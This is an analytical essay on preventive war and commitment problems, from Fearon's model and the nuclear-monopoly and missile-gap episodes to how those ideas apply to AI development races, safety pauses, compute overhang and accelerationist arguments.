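### A promise nobody can enforce

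War is destructive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. One reason is that they have secrets and an incentive to bluff. Another, which applies even when they know everything about each other, is that a state growing stronger cannot commit itself to leaving its future strength unused, because no higher authority will hold it to the promise.

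Suppose two countries dispute a province that yields revenue worth 1 now and 1 later. The declining country has an 80% chance of winning a war now and a 50% chance later, and a war at either time would cost it c. Whoever wins a war now keeps the revenue for both periods, so fighting now is worth

0.8 × 2 − c = 1.6 − c

Under peace, the most the rising country can give up now is the whole of the first period's revenue, which is 1. In the second period it will be stronger, and it will offer only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is 0.5 − c. The best possible peace is therefore worth

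1 + (0.5 − c) = 1.5 − c

The declining country does better by fighting, even though its rival has offered everything it can give today. Raising the cost of war does not change this at first, because it also weakens the declining country's threat to fight later and so worsens its later bargain by the same amount. Fighting stops being worthwhile only when the cost reaches 0.6.

If war costs each country 0.2, fighting leaves the declining country with 1.4 and the rising one with 0.2. Both would do better by splitting the revenue 75 to 25 in both periods, which would give them 1.5 and 0.5. The rising country would sign that agreement, but both countries know that in the second period it could cut its rival's share from 0.75 to 0.3 without provoking a war.

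Fearon's own model has no last period. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from the next period on, and δ the weight that governments give to each period compared with the one before. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With the chances from the example (20% rising to 50%) and δ at 0.9, the left side is 0.25. The whole stream of revenue is then worth 10. Even if war cost the declining state half of that, the right side would be only 0.05.

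In this model the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear invasion. Fearon illustrates this with 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been worthless because Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy once the Russian army had grown. Rising states can sometimes avoid this problem by giving up part of their future strength instead of promising not to use it. Fearon mentions the old European custom by which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

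### How much decline is worth a war

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a more general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save between them by not fighting. Let d be the share of the prize that a war would destroy, and Δ the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. For governments that care almost as much about the future as about the present, a preventive war pays if

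Δ(1 − d) > d

The condition gives the smallest decline that could make a war worth fighting.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning needed to justify war |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 43 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

The declining country in the example loses 30 points, so it should fight only if the war would destroy less than about 23% of the prize. If war would destroy half the prize or more, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would not justify it. By this reasoning, preventive war between two well-armed nuclear states should be irrational however fast one of them is rising, but a state would still be strongly tempted to attack before its rival has any nuclear weapons.

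Powell shows that the same condition covers two other situations. One is a large advantage from striking first. If each side would win 60% of the time by attacking and 40% of the time when attacked, a government that keeps negotiating gives its enemy the chance to strike first and gain a 20-point advantage. The other is a dispute over a source of power, such as the Golan Heights, where one concession can leave a state too weak to refuse the next. He also describes a motive that does not depend on decline, which is that a state may prefer to try once to remove a threat rather than pay for deterrence forever.

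Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows mathematically that a slow decline can also lead to war if it goes on long enough, sometimes after a delay. A government that can tolerate each year's loss may still be unwilling to accept the total.

### Do governments act this way?

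The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that closing windows often lead to war. He found preventive arguments before most of the wars he surveyed, from Sparta's fear of Athens to the Arab–Israeli wars. He also argued that a closing window does harm even when nobody decides to start a war, because leaders take more risks in diplomacy, distrust agreements that a stronger rival could later break, and stop negotiating too soon.

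Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, illustrates the first of these effects. In July 1914 he hoped Austria could crush Serbia without a war with Russia and France. But he thought that if war had to come, it was better now than in a year or two, when Germany's enemies would be stronger. His fear of Germany's decline made him more willing to back a plan that might start a world war.

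In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States would probably have bombed the Soviet missiles if President Kennedy and his advisers had believed they had to act on the first day. Most of the advisers found the case for bombing compelling for the first three days. They developed the idea of a blockade only on the fourth day, and they took twelve days to see the promise of the deal that ended the crisis.

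Van Evera tested his theory on Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954. Leaders in all three countries became more aggressive when they thought their advantage was at its peak, and explained their choices in those terms. This is good evidence that they thought about windows, but weaker evidence that windows caused the wars, because leaders also use such arguments to win support for wars they want for other reasons. Van Evera says that Hitler relied on them to persuade sceptical generals.

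Richard Ned Lebow took the opposing view in *Windows of opportunity* (1984). He was sceptical that states start wars to exploit such windows. In an earlier book he had found that fear of decline was a major motive of governments that started several dangerous crises, but provoking a crisis is a smaller step than starting a war.

Governments have let many windows close without attacking. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany had its best chance in years to fight France without facing a strong Russian army. It settled for an international conference. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China could test a bomb. One State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance much less than people feared, which implied that L, the loss from missing the window,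 was smaller than it looked. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb in October 1964.

Statistical studies disagree too. Bell and Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), noted that most earlier tests measured the power states had, while the theory concerns the power leaders expect states to have. They built a model to forecast each state's future strength and found that other states became more likely to attack a state as its expected chance of winning a future war rose. This finding supports the theory, but the model's forecasts may differ from what leaders believed at the time.

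Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* used a data set of wars since 1648 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Powerful and rising states rarely fought mainly for security, and much more often fought for standing, meaning rank and prestige. In his book on the same research, Lebow identified 107 motives behind 94 wars, of which 62 were standing and 19 were security.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and he could find someone in each government who had argued that fighting now was better than fighting later. Lebow asked which motive mattered most. Both can be right if the preventive motive is common but rarely enough by itself to start a war. Fearon reads 1914 this way too. Concern for standing and fear of decline are also hard to separate, because a government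 that fears losing its rank fears decline.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a clear case of a closing window, since people knew the monopoly would end. According to the historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners, but they were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. Some outsiders were blunter, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. He wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy.

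The atomic monopoly gave the United States less of an advantage than it seemed to. The country had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. Its war plans at the time, which *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) calls the "atomic blitz", relied on bombing Soviet cities. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that atomic attacks on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. During such a war, the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe.

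Officials also misjudged the deadline. In the summer of 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Anyone who had relied on that estimate and planned to act in the last year of the American nuclear monopoly would have been too late.

The test made the argument more urgent, because the United States still had far more bombs and could expect to lose that advantage too. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret government paper, warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might be able to do the United States serious damage in a surprise attack. It rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it would probably not force the Soviet leaders to surrender. The paper recommended rapid rearmament instead.

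After the Korean War began in June 1950, some officials publicly supported preventive war. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

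The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that after these public rebukes, officials inside the government kept asking how long the American advantage would last and what to do with it. Their answers changed with the military balance. In 1950 and 1951, while they thought the country was weak, they were cautious. In February 1951 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, opposed a general advance into North Korea because the United States was not yet ready to risk a wider war. Policy hardened as military spending more than tripled, from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. Officials who had ruled out general war over Berlin now planned for one if the Soviet Union attacked the city.

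In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower wondered in a note to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations required the United States to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed considering a deliberate war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. The army's chief of staff objected that this would betray the country's principles. By early 1955 Eisenhower had approved a policy that rejected preventive war and any attempt to provoke a war.

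One of Eisenhower's reasons concerned what would follow a victory. In 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government and millions starving. The earlier formulas give success a value of 1, which may be too high if victory would leave such ruin. Suppose that missing the window would lose 40% of the value at stake. In a now-or-never choice, the highest justified risk is then 40%. If a successful war would preserve only 70% of the value, the limit falls to 14%. If it would preserve less than 60%, the government should not fight even when victory is certain.

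Van Evera accepts that this case shows the limits of his theory. American leaders expected to lose their superiority but remain equal to the Soviet Union, and they knew the war would be terrible, so they took more risks but did not attack. The Soviet Union also changed while they waited. Stalin died in 1953, and under Nikita Khrushchev the Soviet government came to believe that it must avoid nuclear war no matter what, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*. Nobody could have counted on this in 1950. The world came close to nuclear war in 1962, so the decades of peace do not prove that the risk of waiting was small, but an attack would have made nuclear war certain.

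### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Two months later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. That November an official panel led by H. Rowan Gaither told Eisenhower that the American bomber force could soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. Newspapers learned of the report, and critics routinely accused the government of allowing a "missile gap".

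American intelligence agencies estimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in the early 1960s, and they lowered their estimates as those years approached.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers expected |
| --- | --- |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at that time |
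| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The 1958 figure was an estimate of what Soviet industry could build if its leaders made missiles a high priority. The American forecasters assumed the leaders planned to do so, but they had chosen not to. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, took many hours to prepare, and needed a launch site that was expensive and easy to bomb, so the Soviets built only a few and waited for a better design while producing shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe.

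Secrecy made the mistake hard to correct. American U-2 spy planes had found no large missile bases, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the missiles could have been in the rest. The air force gave higher estimates than the army and navy, and it had the most to gain from a large American missile programme. Reconnaissance satellites eventually settled the question. They returned their first photographs in August 1960, and later covered the places where the missiles were supposed to be and found almost none.

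Eisenhower doubted the missile gap and refused to pay for the largest crash programmes, but he could not publish the evidence from secret flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. By that autumn it was clear that the United States was well ahead, with dozens of ICBMs, missiles aboard submarines and hundreds of long-range bombers. Kennedy's government still went on to order 1,000 new Minuteman missiles.

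The belief in a missile gap helped produce a huge American arms programme, though it did not lead the United States to start a war. The programme outlasted the evidence for the gap, partly because officials, contractors and voters were by then committed to it. The CIA had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, in 1949. It and other US intelligence agencies then expected Soviet missiles far sooner, and in far larger numbers, than the Soviet Union deployed them. The surprise of the bomb, and later of Sputnik, may well have made the agencies more afraid of underestimating the Soviet Union again.

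### Wrong about the window, or about what lies beyond it

Those who believed in the missile gap were wrong about the window itself. The United States was not about to fall behind, so the question of how much to risk to prevent it should not have arisen. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 belongs here too. The political scientist Matthew Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, describes it as a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors afterwards found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme. (Kocher also thinks that the same logic could one day bring the United States and China into conflict.)

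Leaders can also be right that a window is closing but wrong about what comes after it. Japan's government correctly believed in 1941 that it would soon be much weaker. The United States had cut off Japan's oil in July, and Japanese reserves would last two years at most. Japan's naval planners expected their fleet to fall from 70% of the size of the American fleet in late 1941 to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

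Japan's leaders gave far less thought to the alternatives. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. The top policy meetings never seriously examined whether Japan could beat a country with about ten times its industrial power. When someone proposed more analysis in October, the army's chief of staff said they could not spare four or five days for it. Tojo had also opposed exploring a compromise with the United States because it would take too long. Giving up most of the empire in 1941 would have been humiliating, but it is hard to believe it would have been worse than the war, which killed more than two million Japanese and ended in foreign occupation.

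In the terms used earlier, Japan's leaders had a good estimate of the closing rate, put L close to 100%, and hardly estimated r at all. Their error is harder to spot than the one behind the missile gap, because the facts they collected were accurate. A government can confirm every week that it is losing ground and take this as proof that it must act, even though that evidence doesn't show whether acting would go well.

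### When the fear was right

Some declining powers have been right to be afraid. Japan had attacked Russia in 1904 for similar reasons. Russia was strengthening its forces in the Far East and had refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria despite repeated Japanese offers. Japan's leaders had better intelligence than the Russians, and their army chief of staff put the chance of victory at about one in two if Japan attacked immediately. Japan won, but more than 70,000 Japanese died. Japan could easily have lost, so its victory is only modest evidence that its leaders were right to take the gamble.

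The experience of Britain and France in the 1930s suggests that patience is not always wise. Together they spent about six times as much as Germany on defence in 1930 and twice as much in 1933, the year Hitler came to power. Germany overtook them in 1935, and in 1937 and 1938 it outspent them by about two to one. They did have a window in which to act, and what happened after it closed was as bad as almost anyone had feared. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, later remarked that France should have attacked while Germany was weak.

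While the window was open, however, Hitler kept telling the world that he wanted peace. A rising state that plans aggression has good reason to hide its plans until it is strong, so its rivals may learn how much they stand to lose only after it has become harder to stop. Powell points out that Britain became confident that it could not satisfy Hitler only after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939. By then, the favourable moment to act had passed. But in 1933 a peaceful state recovering its strength would have looked much like Germany, and a government that attacked every such state would have fought many needless wars.

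A government that expects to decline can also use its remaining strength to bargain. The Gaither panel, and an earlier one led by James Killian, advised Eisenhower to seek a settlement with the Soviet Union while the United States was still ahead. Van Evera found that declining powers do this less often than they take risks. Fearon's argument helps explain why, since a rival can break its word once it is stronger. An agreement is more likely to last if it limits the growth of the rival's strength, for example by capping weapons that both sides can count, because the declining power then relies less on promises about how the rival will use that strength.

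## How acting on the belief changes the window

The break-even formula takes the closing rate as given. But if a window is closing because a rival is catching up, the rate depends on how fast the rival works, and the rival may be hurrying because it thinks its own window is closing.

Suppose two AI companies each have a system that carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, and safety work lowers that risk by 20% a year (g). Each company believes there is a 10% chance per year (h) that the other will deploy first, and would lose half the value at stake (L) if that happened. The break-even risk, hL / (h + g), is 17%, so both should keep working on safety for about two years before deploying.

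Then the first company hears a false rumour that the second is racing, and raises its estimate of h to 30%. Its break-even risk also rises to 30%, so deploying now looks better than waiting, and it starts preparing to launch. The second company notices, does the same calculation, this time with accurate information, and starts hurrying too, which makes the rumour true.

| What changes | h | g | L | Break-even risk |
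| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both work at a normal pace | 10% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Each expects the other to race | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Both move staff from safety work to speed | 30% | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| Each comes to dread the other's victory | 30% | 10% | 80% | 60% |

The companies now have reason to accept far more risk, although their systems are no safer. If they had instead convinced each other at the start that they had slowed down, and h had fallen to 5%, the break-even risk would be 10% and they would have reason to wait more than four years.

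### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how far competition could push developers to neglect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

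A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to an L of 100%.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

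se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher µ increases safety, because skill then matters more in the race and a team gains less by taking fewer precautions.

With µ at 2, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only a team's own known | Everyone's known |
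| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know everyone's capability. A leader that knows it is far ahead takes every precaution, but one that knows a rival is close behind takes almost none. Teams that know nothing about capability can't tell whether the race is close, so they don't have that reason to skip precautions.

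The pattern has exceptions. If enmity and µ are both low, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects and building trust to reduce enmity. They also consider keeping capabilities secret, but point out that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

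### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

The teams in that model choose their safety once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. The firms risk disaster whenever the leader's technology is ahead of safety. Both race if that risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. In between, racing and restraint can each be stable, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

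Secrecy is harmful here because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break a tacit agreement to go slowly. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that can stop for good but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Both may race until disaster strikes if the delay is long enough or if each has too little trust that the other is rational. A shorter delay isn't always better, though, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

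These results are compatible with the earlier one because they concern different information. A leader may cut corners out of fear when it learns that a rival is close behind, but promptly learning that the rival has slowed down gives it a reason to slow down too. Governments that want to calm a race should therefore prioritize inspecting the pace of development over ranking each country's models.

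*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition could speed up the last stage of development, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies would get through this stage in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the common rule that suited them best, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit would be lost.

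Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the strength of competition to match, so the model isn't evidence that companies will race that fast. It is more useful for comparing remedies. In the model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

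People in a laboratory game show some of the same behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 participants into two-player races of uncertain length. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race.

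The odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just made one. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, and raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The evidence that falling behind made players less careful is weaker than the title suggests, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed. Players who moved unsafely also risked only their own winnings, so the game is weak evidence of how people behave when a mistake could harm everyone.

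### Can talk of a race start one?

Whether a rumour can start a race depends on how dangerous the players think the technology is. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) shows this with a simple game. Two players can each build a powerful AI or hold back, and building costs 1 unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose 10 units. If they avoid that loss, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. A player's average result is as follows.

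| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player should do whatever the other does. If the stakes stay the same but the risk changes, a player should always build when the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and never build when it is above 90%. Between those levels, the decision depends on what the player expects the rival to do. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, a player should build if they think the rival is more than 20% likely to build, so a plausible rumour is enough. At 75%, they should build only if they think the rival is more than 80% likely to. Grace invented the stakes, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern suggests that people who take the danger seriously are harder to rush into building.

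In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that race rhetoric, as well as an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to work together. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts American companies' pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

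Transformer, a publication about AI, gives an example of how the belief could become self-fulfilling. In the summer of 2025 the US government published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One person's remark is thin evidence, but it is plausible that American officials who announce a race could weaken the people in China who might have slowed it down.

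One could reply that some races are real whatever anyone says about them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in 2018 that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Transformer reports that the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, though they spend far less on it than American companies do. Graylin says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition is real but the usual account of it is incomplete.

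Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the strongest case that incentives alone can produce a race. Suppose deployment has probability q of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone by D. If there is no catastrophe, whoever deploys first wins a prize worth V and the loser gets nothing. The expected value of deploying first is (1 − q)V − qD, and the expected value of letting a rival deploy first is −qD. The difference is (1 − q)V, which doesn't depend on D, so making the catastrophe worse would not deter either side.

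The argument depends on the rival deploying anyway and on second place being worth almost nothing. Tan defends the first premise by assuming that the race is already under way. But if both sides might hold back, the risk of catastrophe matters to the decision again, because holding back could prevent it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) accordingly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Tan's result therefore applies to people who are already convinced that their rival won't stop, a belief that race rhetoric encourages.

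Rhetoric can also raise L by making second place sound unbearable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find lagging behind unacceptable might tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI. Racing can also defeat its own purpose. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, rivals quickly copy advances in AI, so a country that speeds up may speed up its pursuers too. Sarah Kreps, however, argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI could improve strategic stability.

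### Warnings and pauses that come too early

People who want to slow AI down can also narrow their own window. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would do more good. Campaigners may also lose credibility if nobody heeds their call for a pause and no catastrophe follows.

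That second danger is hard to avoid even when warnings are accurate. Someone who correctly estimates a 20% chance of disaster will appear wrong four times out of five.

The list also includes the possibility that developers would continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. If the pause exempts national security, research might move into the military, where outsiders can see less of it. Campaigners might convince governments that AI is so strategically important that they must compete harder, which would raise h. After an international agreement, some countries might cheat, and others might start a conflict by accusing them.

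A pause that held could also do harm. It might cause a recession, leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce, or require a system of control that makes governments more authoritarian. It might also become permanent, Bostrom suggests, because people who dread a launch today may dread it just as much on each new launch date.

Bostrom thinks the risks of a pause depend on who pauses. A leading company that uses its lead to work on safety avoids most of them, because it needs no new regulator and will start again when a competitor catches up. But such a pause would now last only months. A government could impose a longer one, with more risk of bureaucracy and military secrecy. A worldwide ban could stop development from continuing elsewhere, but it would be the most likely to become permanent.

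Grace had answered several of these worries in 2022. Even a delay of a year or two could be valuable, because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and the public might come to support a longer delay. Grace also notes that people have held back many valuable technologies, including human cloning, often without a treaty. Regulators don't need to understand a field well to slow it down, since clumsy rules often do that.

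The last answer only partly addresses Bostrom's concern that clumsy rules might slow useful products and leave the dangerous research alone. In one of Grace's examples, American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s for vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban shows that societies can restrain a valuable technology for decades, but also that restraint can last far too long.

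Bostrom fears that an early pause would use up people's willingness to pause, while Grace thinks that a year of delay might increase it. Recent history slightly favours Grace. AI companies ignored calls for a pause in 2023, and no catastrophe followed. Yet in September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, the heads of several leading American AI companies backed Amodei's call to slow down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking for the means to do it. The earlier warnings evidently hadn't discredited the idea. But if there had been a pause and people had lost jobs and money because of it, they might have been less patient.

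There is still a good case for saving a limited delay until it would reduce risk the most. If a system carries a 40% risk and a year of safety work now would cut that by a tenth, a one-year pause now brings it down to 36%. If researchers could halve the same risk once they had a more advanced model to study, pausing then would bring it down to 20%. Grace accepts that this argument is plausible, but doubts that anyone has settled it. The argument also depends on people recognising the right moment and still being able to stop.

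### The overhang

A pause could also create risks later. If companies stop training stronger models while chipmakers and researchers keep improving hardware and algorithms, the companies could leap ahead when the pause ends. People call this unused potential an overhang. Bostrom worries that such a leap would be riskier than steady progress, partly because society wouldn't have had a chance to get used to the models in between. In the worst case, the pause would last until anyone could run a dangerous model on a home computer.

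Gan's model gives a rough idea of the scale. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so after a two-year pause in capability research the companies would have 16 times as much. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so they would then advance about four times as fast as they could have before the pause. Diminishing returns also limit how much slowing down delays progress. A company that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its computing power takes 22 months to finish the last stage instead of 18.

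But safety research continues during the pause. At Gan's assumed rate, two years of research would cut the danger at any given level of capability by about 87%, so the pause could be worthwhile despite the overhang. The model may overstate the value of pauses, because it assumes that a sudden gain in capability is no more dangerous than a gradual one. Bostrom worries that a sudden gain would be more dangerous.

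The size of an overhang also depends on what people pause. Grace's suggestions for slowing AI include limiting the supply of computing power, which would keep the overhang smaller. A rule that stopped only large training runs would let companies keep stockpiling chips. Grace also mentions the opposite plan of pushing ahead now, so that less untapped potential remains for a sudden jump later. That could work if investment will run short anyway, but if early success attracts more money, the plan would bring the dangerous systems sooner.

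### Who announces the deadline

Many people who say time is running out would gain if others believed them. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California AI safety bill would let China take the lead. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in an influential essay to beat China to AGI, and soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

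Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Each company recommends the policy that suits its own business.

People who warn about AI have interests too. A safety institute may raise money more easily if donors think catastrophe is near. A company that is already ahead might welcome rules that hold back smaller rivals, as critics alleged after the calls to slow down in September 2026. Government departments also have interests, as the American air force did during the missile gap.

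None of this proves a claim false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival country is about to take the lead, and a contractor who would announce this whether or not it was true now announces it. The official should neither raise nor lower the estimate, because the contractor would have said the same thing either way. If the warning instead comes from an analyst who detects 80% of real threats and raises a false alarm 20% of the time when there is no threat, the official should raise the estimate to 63%.

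People can also sincerely hold beliefs that serve their interests, since those who believe that AI will soon transform the world are more likely to start AI companies, invest in chips or work on safety. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are true believers. It also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. This funding is a reason to check Transformer's claim that China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, which anyone can do by reading the strategy.

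## The argument for using the boom while it lasts

Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, often argue that conditions for progress are unusually good and will not last. They may mean the money being invested in AI, the supply of chips and researchers, or the survival of a scientific civilisation. These windows close at different rates and have different values of L, so they justify very different amounts of risk.

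### A window for civilisation

The broadest version of the argument predates the boom. *Why safety is not safe* (2009), by a blogger writing as rwallace, opens a thousand years in the future, where a librarian travelling by horse and cart tries and fails to learn what became of the people who flew to the Moon. Their civilisation had lost the ability to progress, rather than being destroyed by war or plague, and humanity eventually dies out on a warming Earth.

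rwallace had China in mind. Its ocean-going ships were arguably better than Europe's in the 15th century, and by the 16th its great fleets had vanished, for reasons that historians still dispute. When one civilisation faltered in the past, another carried on, but globalisation may soon leave no other. Nobody can know when the present window will close or whether it would ever reopen, so rwallace wanted more advanced technology as soon as possible.

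This puts L at about 100%, because a species that never leaves Earth must eventually die with it. rwallace gave no closing rate, but the break-even formula, hL / (h + g), shows what different guesses at that rate would justify.

| Chance that the window closes for good within a century | Closing rate (h) | Break-even risk if g is 10% | Break-even risk if g is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.7% a year | 6.5% | 41% |
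| 10% | 0.1% a year | 1% | 9.5% |

Even in the first row, waiting five years would carry only a 3.4% chance of losing everything, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to below about 17%. The argument is therefore good against permanent caution but weak against a delay of a few years.

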